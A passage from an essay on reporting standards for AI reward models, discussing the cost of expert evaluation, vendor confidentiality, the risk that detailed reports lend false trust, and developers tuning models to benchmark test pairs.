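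The objection is stronger when an expert needs hours for each judgement. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long research reports, notes that using only human experts for evaluation at the scale of training would be prohibitively expensive. A sample of 150 is far smaller, but could still take months of expert time. Estimating the contested share for a large model may also require training several reward models. It seems reasonable to require less for a reward used to recommend films than for one used to drive a car.

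Confidentiality can also limit what a report discloses. Lambert says that contracts with data vendors often restrict publication, and companies treat preference data as valuable property. A developer can describe how pairs were chosen without publishing them, but outsiders then can't check the result. Wan and colleagues gave IBM 95 out of 100 for transparency, so at least one large company can disclose extensively. They also found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were more open, and left the real downsides of transparency to further research.

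The worry that a long, careful report might make a bad reward look trustworthy is harder to answer. Gilbert and colleagues cite research in which doctors deferred more often to an algorithm's incorrect recommendation when it came with a paragraph of reasoning. They give worked examples of their template but no evidence that readers make better decisions with it.

Developers could also optimize for the tests in the report. *RewardBench 2* found that scores on the two versions of the benchmark were less closely related for outside models than for its own, and suggests that developers may have tuned their models to the original. Developers could tune a driving reward to fixed test pairs in the same way. An inferred safeguard is to have someone other than the developer draw fresh pairs after the reward is final, and to print the test's limits next to its result. For example, "less than 2%" should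 appear on the same line as a note that the figure comes from logged trips and does not measure how bad the remaining disagreements are.
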